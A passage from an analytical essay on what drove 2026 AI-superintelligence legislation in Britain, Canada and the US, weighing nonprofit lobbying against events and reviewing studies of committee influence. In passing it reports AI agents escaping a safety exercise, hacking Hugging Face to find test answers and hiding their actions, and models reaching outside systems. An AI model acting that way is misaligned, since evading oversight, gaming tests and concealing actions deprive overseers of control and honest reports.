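| 1–13 September 2026 | Sobel introduces his bill | Sanders and Casar announce theirs; Jacob Coxon resigns; company leaders call for slower development | UK declines to support Sobel's bill |
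| 14–17 September 2026 | | UK human rights committee publishes its report | Trump rejects guardrails; Carney proposes a board; Canada and Germany fund LawZero |
| November 2026 | | Cyber-attack disrupts Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Trump mentions "joint guardrails"; Burnham proposes his compact |

The July incident gave legislators a new example. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If so, an outside inspector who relied on the company's account during those two weeks would have been misinformed, even by honest staff.

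Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq, the details suggested that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, and that they had not deliberately tried to escape. If so, these incidents are weaker evidence that AI already resists control than deliberate escape attempts would be.

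ControlAI's influence on Sobel's bill is the clearest case, because everyone involved agrees on who drafted it. ControlAI had published the draft by May, so the July incident cannot explain most of what it contains. Sobel had already called for a similar law in December 2025, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). It would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and set up a regime to monitor development. He sat on the committee that heard Yampolskiy ask for a ban that same month, but ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for a year, so its private work is at least as likely to explain his position as any public hearing.

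The Canadian statement also came after the testimony and repeats a phrase from it. But ControlAI employed the witnesses and wrote the statement, so the shared wording does not show that legislators had adopted the idea themselves. The Bloc Québécois's support is more interesting because one of its members, Luc Thériault, had repeatedly questioned witnesses about verification. However, he had already cited the 2023 extinction statement when he proposed the study, so his interest predates the hearings, though they may have strengthened it.

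Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same week that Sobel introduced the bill. Miotti says that within three days more than 70 parliamentarians had called on Burnham to adopt it. ControlAI had needed about a year to get its first 100 signatures, for a milder request. Many of the 70 had probably signed before, in which case Coxon's warning led existing supporters to ask for more. It would have been unlikely to do so as quickly without the bill and the list of sympathetic members that ControlAI already had. Both the campaign and Coxon's warning seem to have contributed, but any estimate of how much each did would be a guess.

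Government positions fit this explanation less well. The British government had heard from the campaign and seen the hearings by February, but on 8 September it still would not support a ban. Burnham changed his tone after the July incident, Coxon's resignation and the company leaders' appeals. On 30 November he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

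Before introducing his bill, Sobel had argued that AI safety must form part of Britain's G20 presidency, and Burnham later put it at the top of the agenda. That sequence is consistent with influence, but a British government that already had a well-funded AI institute and was about to chair the G20 might well have prioritised AI safety without him. The change of prime minister in July is another possible cause, since a new leader can drop a predecessor's policy more easily than the predecessor can.

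Carney's proposal looks even less like a response to the witnesses. They mostly asked Canada to negotiate a prohibition, whereas he suggested a coordinating body modelled on one he had chaired from 2011 to 2018. Sanders and Casar also had other reasons. Their announcement cites the summer's incidents, as well as promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if safety fell behind. Trump's reaction shows that even company leaders could not count on persuading a government. Two days before Trump's post, Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

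Some officials and executives distrusted the company leaders' motives. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said those at the top wanted everyone behind them to slow down so that they could stay there. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules and saw a risk of regulatory capture. Gomez competes with Anthropic, so he has an interest too. If a government discounts a company's warning because it distrusts the company's motives, it may give more weight to a warning from a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

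A timeline can also miss slow influence. Testimony might have made an official more willing to believe the news from OpenAI in July, and nonprofits may have helped shape the views of engineers such as Coxon. The order of events therefore cannot show that the testimony made no difference.

### What political scientists have measured

The Niskanen Center describes a study in which Adam Zelizer gave American state legislators private briefings on pending bills. Legislators who were briefed became more likely to cosponsor the bills, and so did legislators who shared their offices. This makes it more plausible that ControlAI's briefings won some of its signatures. But cosponsoring a bill is closer to signing a campaign statement than to changing what a government does, and legislators don't have to accept a forecast about superintelligence to be persuaded by a briefing on a state bill.

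Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013) examines the later stage, when a committee tries to influence ministers. It compares the recommendations of seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010 with the government's replies and its eventual actions. Governments accepted about 40% of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. Calls for major changes succeeded less often, about a third of the time.

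At the 40% rate, the government would accept eight of the 20 recommendations on AI that the Joint Committee on Human Rights made in September. The average does not show which eight, and ministers would find it much easier to promise better information for the public than to ban a technology. Acceptance also does not prove influence, because committees sometimes recommend what a government already intends to do. But Benton and Russell found that committees affect policy in ways that acceptance rates do not measure. For example, officials may prepare a decision more carefully because they expect a committee to question them about it.

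A nonprofit witness is one step further from government policy than a committee is, because the committee must adopt the witness's idea before the government can accept it. If a committee took up half of a witness's major proposals and the government accepted a third of those, one in six would become policy. The half is a made-up figure, and is probably too high for a proposal as technical as inspecting foreign data centres. A treaty would also need the agreement of other governments, which no British committee can question.

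In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You sorted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 US congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 by type of organisation. About 25% were government officials, 8.5% came from think tanks and universities, and 7.5% came from nonprofits. An organisation like MIRI, which does research and argues for a policy, could fit either of the last two groups.

Ban and colleagues compared legislative hearings in the House on a specific bill with those that explored a subject more generally. Researchers made up a larger share of witnesses at the exploratory hearings, while committees considering a bill turned more to labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. This suggests that verification specialists have their best chance of being heard before legislators have committed to a text. Most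 of the Canadian hearings on AI were exploratory.

The study also measured how analytical the testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and evidence. Officials and researchers scored highest, but officials used only roughly 32 more of these words than ordinary citizens did, in testimony that averaged about 1,923 words. The count also doesn't measure whether an argument is sound, so a witness who wrongly explained how a chip could prove what it was computing might score very well.

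In 1995 the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. The two House committees that had used the office most then cut their invitations to witnesses from think tanks and universities by at least 24% relative to other committees, rather than inviting more to replace its advice. This is the finding most relevant to verification, but two committees are a small sample, and Congress reduced committee staff at the same time, which may account for some of the fall.

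These results cover invitations and do not show whether the witnesses changed any law. They also leave out select committees such as the one that heard Beall, and they may not apply in Ottawa or London, where members choose witnesses differently. But Ban and colleagues' explanation for the fall probably applies to AI verification anywhere. A committee needs staff with some technical knowledge to find the right expert, and without them it may not know that anyone studies power meters or chip security.
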